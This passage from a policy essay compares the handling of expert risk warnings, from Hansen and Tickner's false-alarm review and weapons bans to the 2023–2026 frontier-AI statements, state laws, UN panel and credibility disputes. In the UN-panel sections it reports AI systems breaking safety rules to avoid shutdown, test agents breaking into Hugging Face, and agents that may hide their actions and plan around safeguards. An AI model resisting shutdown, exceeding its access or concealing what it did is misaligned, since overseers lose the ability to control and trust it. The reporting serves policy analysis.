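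Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that somebody had described as over-regulation, most of them from four books and articles. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least 67 percent confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. For this they relied on reviews by international bodies where they could, then on national ones, and otherwise on journal articles. Their full list divides as follows:

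| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 27 | Asbestos in schools |
| Evidence still unsettled | 33 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms led to a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American limits on irradiated food, and extra maize planting in 1971 to make up for a crop disease that did much less damage than officials had feared.

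The swine flu case is the most instructive because the experts agreed and the government followed their advice. In January 1976 a new strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the threat became clearer, but the advisory committee never properly discussed this sensible alternative. The experts President Ford consulted voted unanimously for mass vaccination. Their unanimity persuaded him but hid the option of storing the vaccine. About 40 million people had been vaccinated by the time officials suspended the programme over its link to a rare nerve disease, and the epidemic never came.

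The figure of four in 88 counts only mistaken rules, so it excludes the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, even though the scare reduced vaccination in Britain. Because critics chose the cases, the figure does not measure the error rate of regulation in general. It also depends heavily on the 33 unsettled cases. False alarms make up 4.5 percent of the whole list, but 13 percent of the 31 cases in which Hansen and Tickner found either a real risk or a false alarm. If every unsettled risk proved harmless, and regulators had acted on all of them, the share would reach 42 percent.

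The verdicts may also be biased. Hansen and Tickner favour precaution and published the review in a series that argues for it. They acknowledged that other researchers might sort the cases differently. Cox's *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) had already criticised an earlier version, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner's *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), which found the same four false alarms. Cox objected that this version labelled risks as real on weak grounds, such as regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions or statistical associations that might not be causal. The list gives this complaint some support. For example, it classes the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although the US Food and Drug Administration regards it as safe.

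The review still refutes the claim that critics had documented a long list of proven false alarms, but it doesn't establish that false alarms are rare. A fairer test would draw warnings at random from a given period, including those nobody acted on, and have reviewers judge the evidence without knowing what governments did.

### Seven cases side by side

The table compares the four main historical cases with the three weapons in this section. Several entries are judgements, especially those on how much a technology mattered to its owners.

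| Case | Visible victims | Importance to owners | Experts behind the warning | Measurable threshold | Organised opponents | Forum and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | Many | Modest, according to the officers who backed a ban | Surgeons, deminers, retired officers | None needed | Defence ministries, some generals | Stand-alone treaty; ban in 1997 |
| Cluster munitions | Many | High for large armies | Bomb disposal officer, defence scientist, campaigner | Failure rate, then design rules | States that owned newer bomblets | Stand-alone treaty; ban in 2008 |
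| Recombinant DNA | None | High for biologists | The researchers themselves | Graded laboratory precautions | Few until Congress considered laws | US funding agency; guidelines in 1976 |
| Climate change | Widely spread, hard to attribute | Very high | Mostly university and government scientists | Temperature and emissions | Fuel companies and exporting states | UN talks by consensus; voluntary targets |
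| Blinding lasers | None, but easy to imagine | Low | Specialists convened by the Red Cross | Vision worse than 20/200 | Few | CCW; ban in 1995 |
| Depleted uranium | Claimed, cause disputed | High for some tank armies | Divided | None agreed | United States, Britain, France | UN resolutions; no treaty |
| Autonomous weapons | Few documented | High and rising | Mostly academics, with some dissent | None agreed | United States, Russia | CCW; talks continue |

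The most consistent pattern is that governments restrict a technology more readily when its owners can do without it. This fits the quick ban on blinding laser weapons and the weak rules on emissions. The recombinant DNA guidelines are only an apparent exception, because they let most of the research continue. The reasoning may be circular, though. In 1994 military experts unanimously called landmines irreplaceable, and people began to describe them as dispensable partly because the campaign against them succeeded.

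The forum also matters, mainly because it determines who can block a ban. The CCW banned blinding lasers because no member objected strongly enough to block it. The stand-alone talks produced bans on two weapons that armies already used, but several of the countries that owned the most of them did not join.

The other features predict success less well than campaigners might hope. Visible victims helped the campaigns against mines and bomblets, but biologists and laser specialists won rules without any. Their success counts against the idea that warnings about future harm usually fail, though both groups asked for limits that the technology's owners could accept. Independent experts had no clear advantage either. Molecular biologists, who had an obvious stake in the result, got rules within three years, while climate scientists waited decades for weaker ones. Good measurements did not guarantee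 strong rules, since climate policy has some of the best, and the landmine treaty needed no threshold because it banned the whole category.

Seven cases are too few to separate these influences. Even with only two possible values each, six features give 64 combinations, and the table contains at most seven. Importance to owners and organised opposition also tend to occur together, so their effects are hard to tell apart. The cases are also not independent, because the landmine campaign's success inspired the cluster munitions and killer robot campaigns, and some of its staff went on to work for them.

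## Warnings about advanced AI from 2023 to 2026

Insiders were among the first to speak out in the campaigns over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Campaigners against landmines, by contrast, had to look for generals who would speak against one of their own weapons. In 2023, scientists who had helped invent the AI technology and executives who were selling it signed warnings. By March 2026, unions, churches and parents' groups had joined them, but the rules that followed were mostly narrower than the warnings.

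### Two statements in 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2017 AI meeting at Asilomar, asked all laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several campaign groups. Other signatories saw the text only when the institute asked them to sign. By the end of the month they included more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors. The Decoder also found three researchers from Google's DeepMind among them. The letter leaked before its launch, and somebody added false names.

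The institute cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent for the 2023 letter, but the comparison is weak. Berg and his colleagues had paused their own experiments, whereas most people who signed the letter were not training large models, and no major laboratory paused.

The Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a very different text on 30 May. It was a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It also notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. Few people could accuse the executives who signed of not understanding the technology.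 But the sentence contained no demand, so signing it did not commit them to changing anything.

Governments responded quickly, but not with binding limits. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In November 2023, Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. They also backed an international scientific report, which Yoshua Bengio led.

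This resembles Haas's direct route from experts to governments, but officials were also listening to AI companies. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, six days before those executives signed the extinction statement. The public record is not enough to separate the effect of the scientists' warning from that of the companies' private access.

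### Red lines and a conditional ban

The next statements contained clearer demands. On 22 September 2025, as world leaders gathered at the United Nations, campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits that AI must never cross, with robust enforcement. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety led the project with help from Mark Nitzberg of Russell's research centre at Berkeley. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed.

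The signatories had a wider range of experience than the 2023 signatories. Ahmet Üzümcü had run the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, and Jean Jouzel had been a vice-chair of an IPCC working group. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed, as did several leading Chinese scientists and the Chinese AI company Z.ai.

The organisers of the red lines campaign offered examples, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, but did not endorse any particular red line and left the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Norway's "unacceptable harm" wording on cluster munitions had been similarly open, but Norway could settle its meaning over a series of conferences. The red lines campaign had a deadline but no negotiation, and governments had not reached an agreement by early December 2026.

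Red lines for AI would be difficult to define. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, separates forbidden uses, such as mass surveillance, from forbidden behaviour by AI systems. A rule against an AI system copying itself without permission is fairly easy to test because the act is identifiable, but a rule against seeking power is much harder to test because an ordinary assistant may also gather computing power or information to finish a task.

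Once regulators had defined a line, developers would have to prove in advance that their systems would not cross it, just as nuclear power station operators must show that a serious accident is extremely unlikely. According to the post, developers of today's language models "probably" could not do this. Its supporters see this as a reason to develop safer designs. A company could object that such a rule would ban its products while appearing only to regulate them.

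In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. This explicitly reversed the burden of proof. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Russell's view that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. Other supporters called it a ban, and the statement itself used the word "prohibition". The disagreement matters because legislators would have to decide what companies may do while scientists are still arguing.

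More than 50,000 people signed the superintelligence statement, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. They included Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist; Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama; and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Military officers had also signed the open letter to Clinton about mines, but they had commanded troops who used the weapon. Mullen could speak with authority about national security, but the claim that nobody knew how to control a superintelligent system still depended on the computer scientists' expertise.

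### Unions, churches and parents

The Future of Life Institute then set out to recruit membership organisations. It invited about 90 people to a meeting at a New Orleans hotel in January 2026. A report by The Verge, reprinted by the Institute for Family Studies as *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), describes church leaders and conservative academics sitting next to union representatives. None of them had known who else was coming. The group completed a text that earlier workshops had drafted, and the institute wrote the preamble, according to the institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026).

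*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) came out on 4 March with 33 principles. One repeats the conditional ban on superintelligence. Others require an off switch for powerful systems and forbid designs that can copy themselves or resist shutdown. But many concern different problems, such as chatbots that form emotional attachments with children, companies using AI to escape liability, and job losses. The endorsers included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the parents' group Parents RISE!

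This was the clearest case in the AI campaigns of researchers' warnings about future systems becoming part of a programme that mass organisations had their own reasons to support. One endorser, Megan Garcia, had sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide. Keck and Sikkink thought campaigns benefit from identifiable victims, which such cases have and a forecast about superintelligence lacks. The risk is that legislators will act only on the harms that have such victims. A state could satisfy many of the declaration's supporters by requiring chatbots to identify themselves as machines, yet do nothing about loss of control.

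The coalition's breadth is easy to overstate. Its list of organisations includes national unions, but also a travel blog and a sports photography site, and several names appear twice. One signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, noted that the principles on liability and competition still needed work. Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, says that the Future of Life Institute was also spending up to $8 million on an advertising campaign in five states, so the institute had paid to generate some of the visible support. Such spending is ordinary in campaigns, but it makes the movement's independent strength hard to measure.

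Other groups have gone further than the superintelligence statement, which covers only systems that don't yet exist. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* records a demand to halt frontier AI worldwide.

### The scientific panel at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly agreed by consensus in August 2025 to set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, and the secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed 40 members, no more than two of any nationality. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. Desmarais (2026) reports in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* that the United States and Paraguay voted against, while Russia and China voted in favour. The panel still includes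 two Americans, because members serve as individuals and not for their governments.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI borrowed the IPCC's rule that its work should inform policy without prescribing it, but left out the IPCC's most distinctive step, in which governments negotiate the summary line by line. According to its *FAQ*, the UN neither reviews nor approves the panel's findings. The panel can therefore publish much faster, but any government can disown its findings because none has accepted the wording in advance. The panel covers only non-military uses of AI, which leaves autonomous weapons to the talks in Geneva.

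The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. Both had signed the call for red lines, and Bengio had also signed the other four statements. In Pielke's terms, they were issue advocates who now had to act as science arbiters. Members must disclose their interests, but Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had links to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

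The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* appeared on 1 July 2026, four months after the members first met. Its central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The members found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, will obey their instructions, and cited laboratory tests in which systems had broken safety rules to avoid being shut down. They also described an "evidence dilemma": governments need evidence before they make large decisions, but by the time it is conclusive, it may be too late to act. Climate scientists faced a similar problem, but AI changes over months rather than decades.

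Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). The UN panel devoted its first thematic brief, released on 21 September, to the incident. Bengio said that researchers had long named three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had occurred together that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory".

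The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's announcement *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) gives two readings of the incident. The simpler one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that today's training methods can leave agents with goals that nobody gave them, and that such agents may break safety rules they understand and hide what they have done. If so, better passwords and firewalls will not be enough, because a more capable agent might understand the safeguards and plan around them.

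The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it doesn't treat the uncertainty as reassuring. The work is careful, though one incident is a small sample and the announcement's headline was more alarming than its qualifications. The incident gave campaigners a documented event outside a laboratory that a minister could understand, which they had lacked since 2023. But people had stopped it, so the brief's gravest warning was still about more capable systems.

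### What California cut

American states had begun to legislate well before the incident. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety's political arm, the youth organisation Encode Justice and the campaigning arm of the Economic Security Project. The Center for AI Safety was promoting a specific bill nine months after it hosted the extinction statement, much as field organisations had campaigned on their own findings about mines.

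Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies. But Fei-Fei Li, a leading computer scientist at Stanford, argued that it would harm academic research and small developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed it. In August Wiener accepted several changes that Anthropic had requested, dropping a proposed state agency and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before a disaster. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

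Newsom then asked three experts to lead a group on frontier AI policy. They were Li, who had opposed the bill, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Their final report, in June 2025, drew lessons from the tobacco and oil industries, where companies had known more about the harm their products did than they told the public. It recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices and report incidents, that outsiders check developers' claims, and that the law protect whistleblowers. It did not support any particular bill.

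Wiener rewrote a smaller bill, SB 53, to match much of this advice. Its sponsors were Encode and the Economic Security Project's campaigning arm, which had both sponsored the vetoed bill, and the Secure AI Project. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Developers of the largest models with annual revenue over $500 million |
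| Safety plan | Write and follow one, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish and follow one |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down fully | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalties | A share of the model's computing cost, for violations that cause serious harm | $1 million per violation |

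Newsom more likely signed SB 53 because its requirements had been cut than because it met his stated objection to SB 1047, which he had vetoed. He had objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones could be just as dangerous. But SB 53 also concentrates on the largest models, and reserves its main duties for the richest companies. Shortly before the final vote, legislators removed even an audit requirement weaker than SB 1047's, and Anthropic endorsed the bill that month. Much of what was left wrote into law what leading companies had already promised in voluntary commitments around the Seoul AI summit of 2024.

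The expert report probably mattered too, because it let Newsom sign a bill that followed advice he had commissioned. Rutherford thought the generals gave ministers similar political cover on landmines. But the report and the cuts came at the same time, so nobody outside the governor's office can tell whether either would have been enough alone. Campaigners kept the issue under discussion for a second year, while companies strongly influenced how much the law required.

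The effect of coalition pressure is easier to see in the legislation it stopped. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which many technology companies wanted. Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed it, as did several Republican governors and many children's groups, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Had the moratorium become law, California's SB 53 might never have taken effect.

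### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. The original bill barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks from January 2027 and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and the maximum fine for a first violation is now $1 million.

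Company interests played a visible part in this. Technology companies argued that different rules in every state would be unworkable, and a single model law suited them better than fifty different ones. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund of more than $100 million to oppose strict state laws. Its first target was Bores, who was running for Congress.

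In July 2026, Illinois adopted SB 315, which requires large developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. It is the first such requirement in any state, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California had twice cut a similar requirement. The summer's break-ins are unlikely to be the reason for the Illinois bill, because it was probably finished before the public knew much about them. It is less clear whether legislators acted on the scientists' warnings, on pressure from campaigners, or on the example of two other states that had passed laws without driving companies away.

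### Declarations in the autumn of 2026

On 21 September, the day the panel released its brief, 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, led by Finland and Norway, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to accept independent evaluation and mandatory testing before release. They asked governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI reached certain levels of capability.

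The leaders mentioned AI systems getting round test safeguards and entering real-world systems before they mentioned warnings from scientists and executives. This order suggests that the incidents made the call urgent, though diplomats often open with the latest news. The brief cannot have prompted the text, since 22 leaders had to agree on the text before the brief came out. The idea of testing by outsiders is also much older than the summer of 2026, so the incidents probably influenced the timing of the call more than its content.

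Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had been foreign minister during the cluster munitions talks and had opened the Oslo conference in 2007. He was again gathering willing states outside a forum that had made little progress. But the call does not mention the earlier treaty and sets no date for negotiations, whereas the Oslo declaration had committed governments to finish a treaty within two years. Three of the signatories, Estonia, Finland and Latvia, had just left the Mine Ban Treaty. Governments may find it easier to support limits on a technology that other countries build than on one they think they need themselves.

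*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) describes the rest of that week. Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face then asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the leaders' words but wanted licences before development and release, criminal liability for executives, and a halt to systems that improve themselves.

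On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary agreement with AI companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Outside audits had been one of the most disputed parts of SB 1047, which some of these companies had opposed two years earlier.

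The incidents are the obvious explanation for the voluntary accord, but company interest fits just as well. Companies have less to fear from an auditor they hire themselves than from one a state requires, and visible self-restraint can weaken the case for a statute. Dworkin had made much the same point to the biologists at Asilomar. Campaigners had spent three years making the subject politically important, but the terms don't show whether the White House was responding to them. The accord's effect will be clearer once the auditors have reported and a company has had to decide whether to act on an unwelcome finding.

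France gathered a smaller group on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society signatories, including Bengio's research organisation, LawZero. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository of non-sensitive results. The companies also agreed to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation, though this requires very little in countries without such standards.

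Five of the six governments had already signed the September call, so France was the only new one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not. The companies had an interest in the "predictable regulatory framework" that the declaration endorsed. Civil society also played a different role than it had in the weapons treaties. The Cluster Munition Coalition had pressed governments from outside and argued against their exceptions, whereas in Paris four research and policy organisations signed the same text as the companies. None of the unions, churches or parents' groups from New Orleans signed. The declaration reflects the expert warning by naming misalignment and loss of control, but it omits the broad coalition's demands for liability and a conditional ban.

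### The case against international rules

Governments that reject international rules have a better argument than their critics usually admit. When the General Assembly voted on the panel, the American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called it an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence. She argued that the UN should not regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition in this century. On this view, a binding rule would put countries that obey it at a disadvantage to those that cheat, and it would let states that have built no frontier models vote on the work of those that have.

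Some of the best evidence of the problems with AI rules comes from people who want them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models or participate meaningfully in governing them. Supporters of red lines admit that developers probably cannot prove their own compliance, so a rival's compliance would be at least as hard to verify. Rules could also entrench leading companies, which can afford the tests. The leaders who signed the September call evidently saw a related danger, since they asked for oversight "without widening the gap" between countries in access to AI's benefits.

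Lovelace's argument does not work against the panel, though, because the panel cannot set or enforce rules, and the General Assembly created it by consensus, without the United States blocking it. It is also unclear whether American companies want what their government is defending, since the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for common standards. The argument is much stronger against the institution that the September signatories wanted to explore, which would verify compliance.

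The distribution of computing power favours the opponents of a treaty. By the panel's figures, the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent. Neither country signed the September call. A treaty without them would cover about a tenth of that power. Cluster munitions campaigners were in a better position when the largest owners of those weapons stayed out of their treaty.

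However, AI companies sell their products in most of the world, which bomblet makers did not need to do. Aguirre wants every country to exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements, and a group of countries with large markets could do so without the consent of the United States or China. They would have to give up some of the best models while they waited for the companies to comply, and few of the September signatories have shown they would accept that.

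## Challenges to the credibility of people who warn about AI

Critics of AI warnings often attack the people who make them. Some question motives, arguing that donors pay for the warnings or that companies profit from them. Others question the evidence, noting that respected researchers disagree or that earlier predictions failed. Listeners have less reason to take a claim on trust when the speaker stands to gain from it, but the claim can still be true. Industry critics accused the climate scientist Ben Santer of tampering, but his finding held up.

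### Donors with ties to AI companies

After Ahmed reported in September 2026 on the links between the UN's scientific panel on AI and the AI companies' donors, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. According to Kahl's *One Expert, Many Seats* (2026), the UN had assessed candidates' declarations of interest before nominating them and agreed on precautions such as recusal where necessary. An expert can therefore have a conflict that the UN knows about and has dealt with.

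Outsiders have little means of checking the independence of the UN Scientific Panel on AI. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) noted that the panel names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions and publishes no declarations of interests from individual members. The European Medicines Agency puts such declarations in a searchable database. Tucker and colleagues wrote that the gaps were "not evidence of capture". Their article had its own ties to the panel and its funders, since Dignum had served on the UN body that proposed the panel and the site that published the article had received Omidyar money.

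One of the panel's indirect ties is to Anthropic, through the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio. He founded the research organisation LawZero, which began with nearly $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). Tallinn invested in Anthropic in 2021, as did Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune finances most of Open Philanthropy. LawZero also won a grant of up to £697,756 from a British government programme while Bengio sat on the programme's advisory board. The government said that the board had no role in choosing grants, but did not answer a question in the House of Lords about what interests board members had declared. Kahl describes these as questions for the institutions, not allegations against Bengio.

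Complaints about this money go back to October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited resources. The foundation had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, who worked on technology policy in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. The foundation had also given $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety some months before the center organised the extinction statement.

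Open Philanthropy had close links to the companies. It had granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, one of its officers sat on Anthropic's board, and its former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. A spokesman, Mike Levine, said that the OpenAI grant was for safety work and bought no shares, and Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. But Open Philanthropy had earlier written that the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also valued ideological diversity. Zwetsloot was more persuasive when he argued that Congress lacked technical staff and was therefore exposed to corporate lobbyists.

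The accusations in 2026 were broader. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, alleged a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, made a similar charge against Anthropic's allies. Civil society coalitions exist to coordinate, and the campaigns against mines and cluster munitions also planned their messages. The complaint becomes fair when groups that share a funder present themselves as independent of one another. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reported a more delicate case, in which a non-profit close to the AI safety movement is paying for news coverage of AI.

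Opponents of regulation also have plenty of money. But Leading the Future, the political fund that Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman backed, reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. By then, funds that favour AI safety rules had become a major force in the midterm elections, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

A less noticed problem is that money for scrutinising AI companies may soon depend on how much those companies are worth. OpenAI brought in the non-profit Redwood Research to help investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Redwood is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, whose chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public (Stan 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*).

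The evidence supports the charge that a few donors with company ties pay for much of the work behind AI warnings. It does not show that these donors dictated any finding. Their funding also does little to explain the warnings of someone like Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely.

### Executives who warn about their own products

Calling a product dangerously powerful can advertise it. In *The death of humanity*, Messer (2026) tells readers that everyone who predicts catastrophe "is selling you something". A more precise objection is regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the industry they are meant to restrain. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress to license developers of advanced AI. Deborah Raji, a researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that only a few companies could afford to comply, so licensing would entrench them.

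Levine replied that rules for frontier models would burden the companies with the most resources and leave start-ups and academics alone. Both arguments can be right, depending on which developers a rule covers. A licence that every developer needs before training a large model would keep newcomers out. California's SB 53 puts its main duties on the richest developers, so small rivals are exempt from them until they grow. Anthropic and OpenAI also disagreed about licensing. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing in 2023 because it "looks like picking winners".

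Critics have better evidence that AI companies weakened regulation than that they invented the danger to obtain it. OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, which they would have welcomed if strict rules benefited large firms. Anthropic obtained cuts to that bill, and the final SB 53 mostly required what leading companies had already promised to do.

Company leaders' warnings about AI have also led to legal action. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks about safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman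 had said that safety work need not wait for one. American antitrust law forbids anticompetitive agreements, and companies that independently say similar things have not necessarily made one. But Amodei's request suggests that the legal risk was real before the lawsuit.

Eight weeks later, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite statements by the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

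The subscribers object to a slowdown in development, while the non-profits object to its continuing. Together, the suits leave executives with little to gain by speaking plainly. Neither complaint proves anything about executives' motives, but a warning is harder to dismiss as free publicity when opposing lawyers can quote it. The 2023 signatories may not have foreseen this risk, and the suits could make future executives more guarded.

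Relying on the companies for evidence weakens the warnings more than the companies' motives do. flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* complains that the panel's passage on the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model cites two pages by Anthropic and a blog post by a participant in one of its projects. Tucker and colleagues make the same point more generally, saying the panel warns that developers assess their own systems but then relies on developers' figures without explaining how it corrects for this. The criticism of the report is sound, but it doesn't show that the figures are wrong. The break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence of dangerous ability because it happened to another company's systems.

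### Researchers who disagree

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, but they disagree about the risk of catastrophe from AI. Hinton and Bengio became alarmed around 2023, while LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not. He argued that language models lacked an understanding of the physical world and could not really plan, that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that engineers would make AI safe step by step, as they had done with jet engines. He was making much the same case when he left Meta at the end of 2025 to develop systems of a different design. Meta also had a stake in the debate, since it gave its models away and opposed SB 1047, so anyone who discounts warnings because of the interests behind them should discount some reassurances too.

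Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton make an argument that depends less on the limits of today's models. They regard AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity or the internet. They argue that new abilities take years or decades to spread through an economy, which gives people time to adapt, and that control does not require solving the alignment of a superintelligence in advance. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that normal does not mean mundane or predictable, and explain why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research and soon escape human control.

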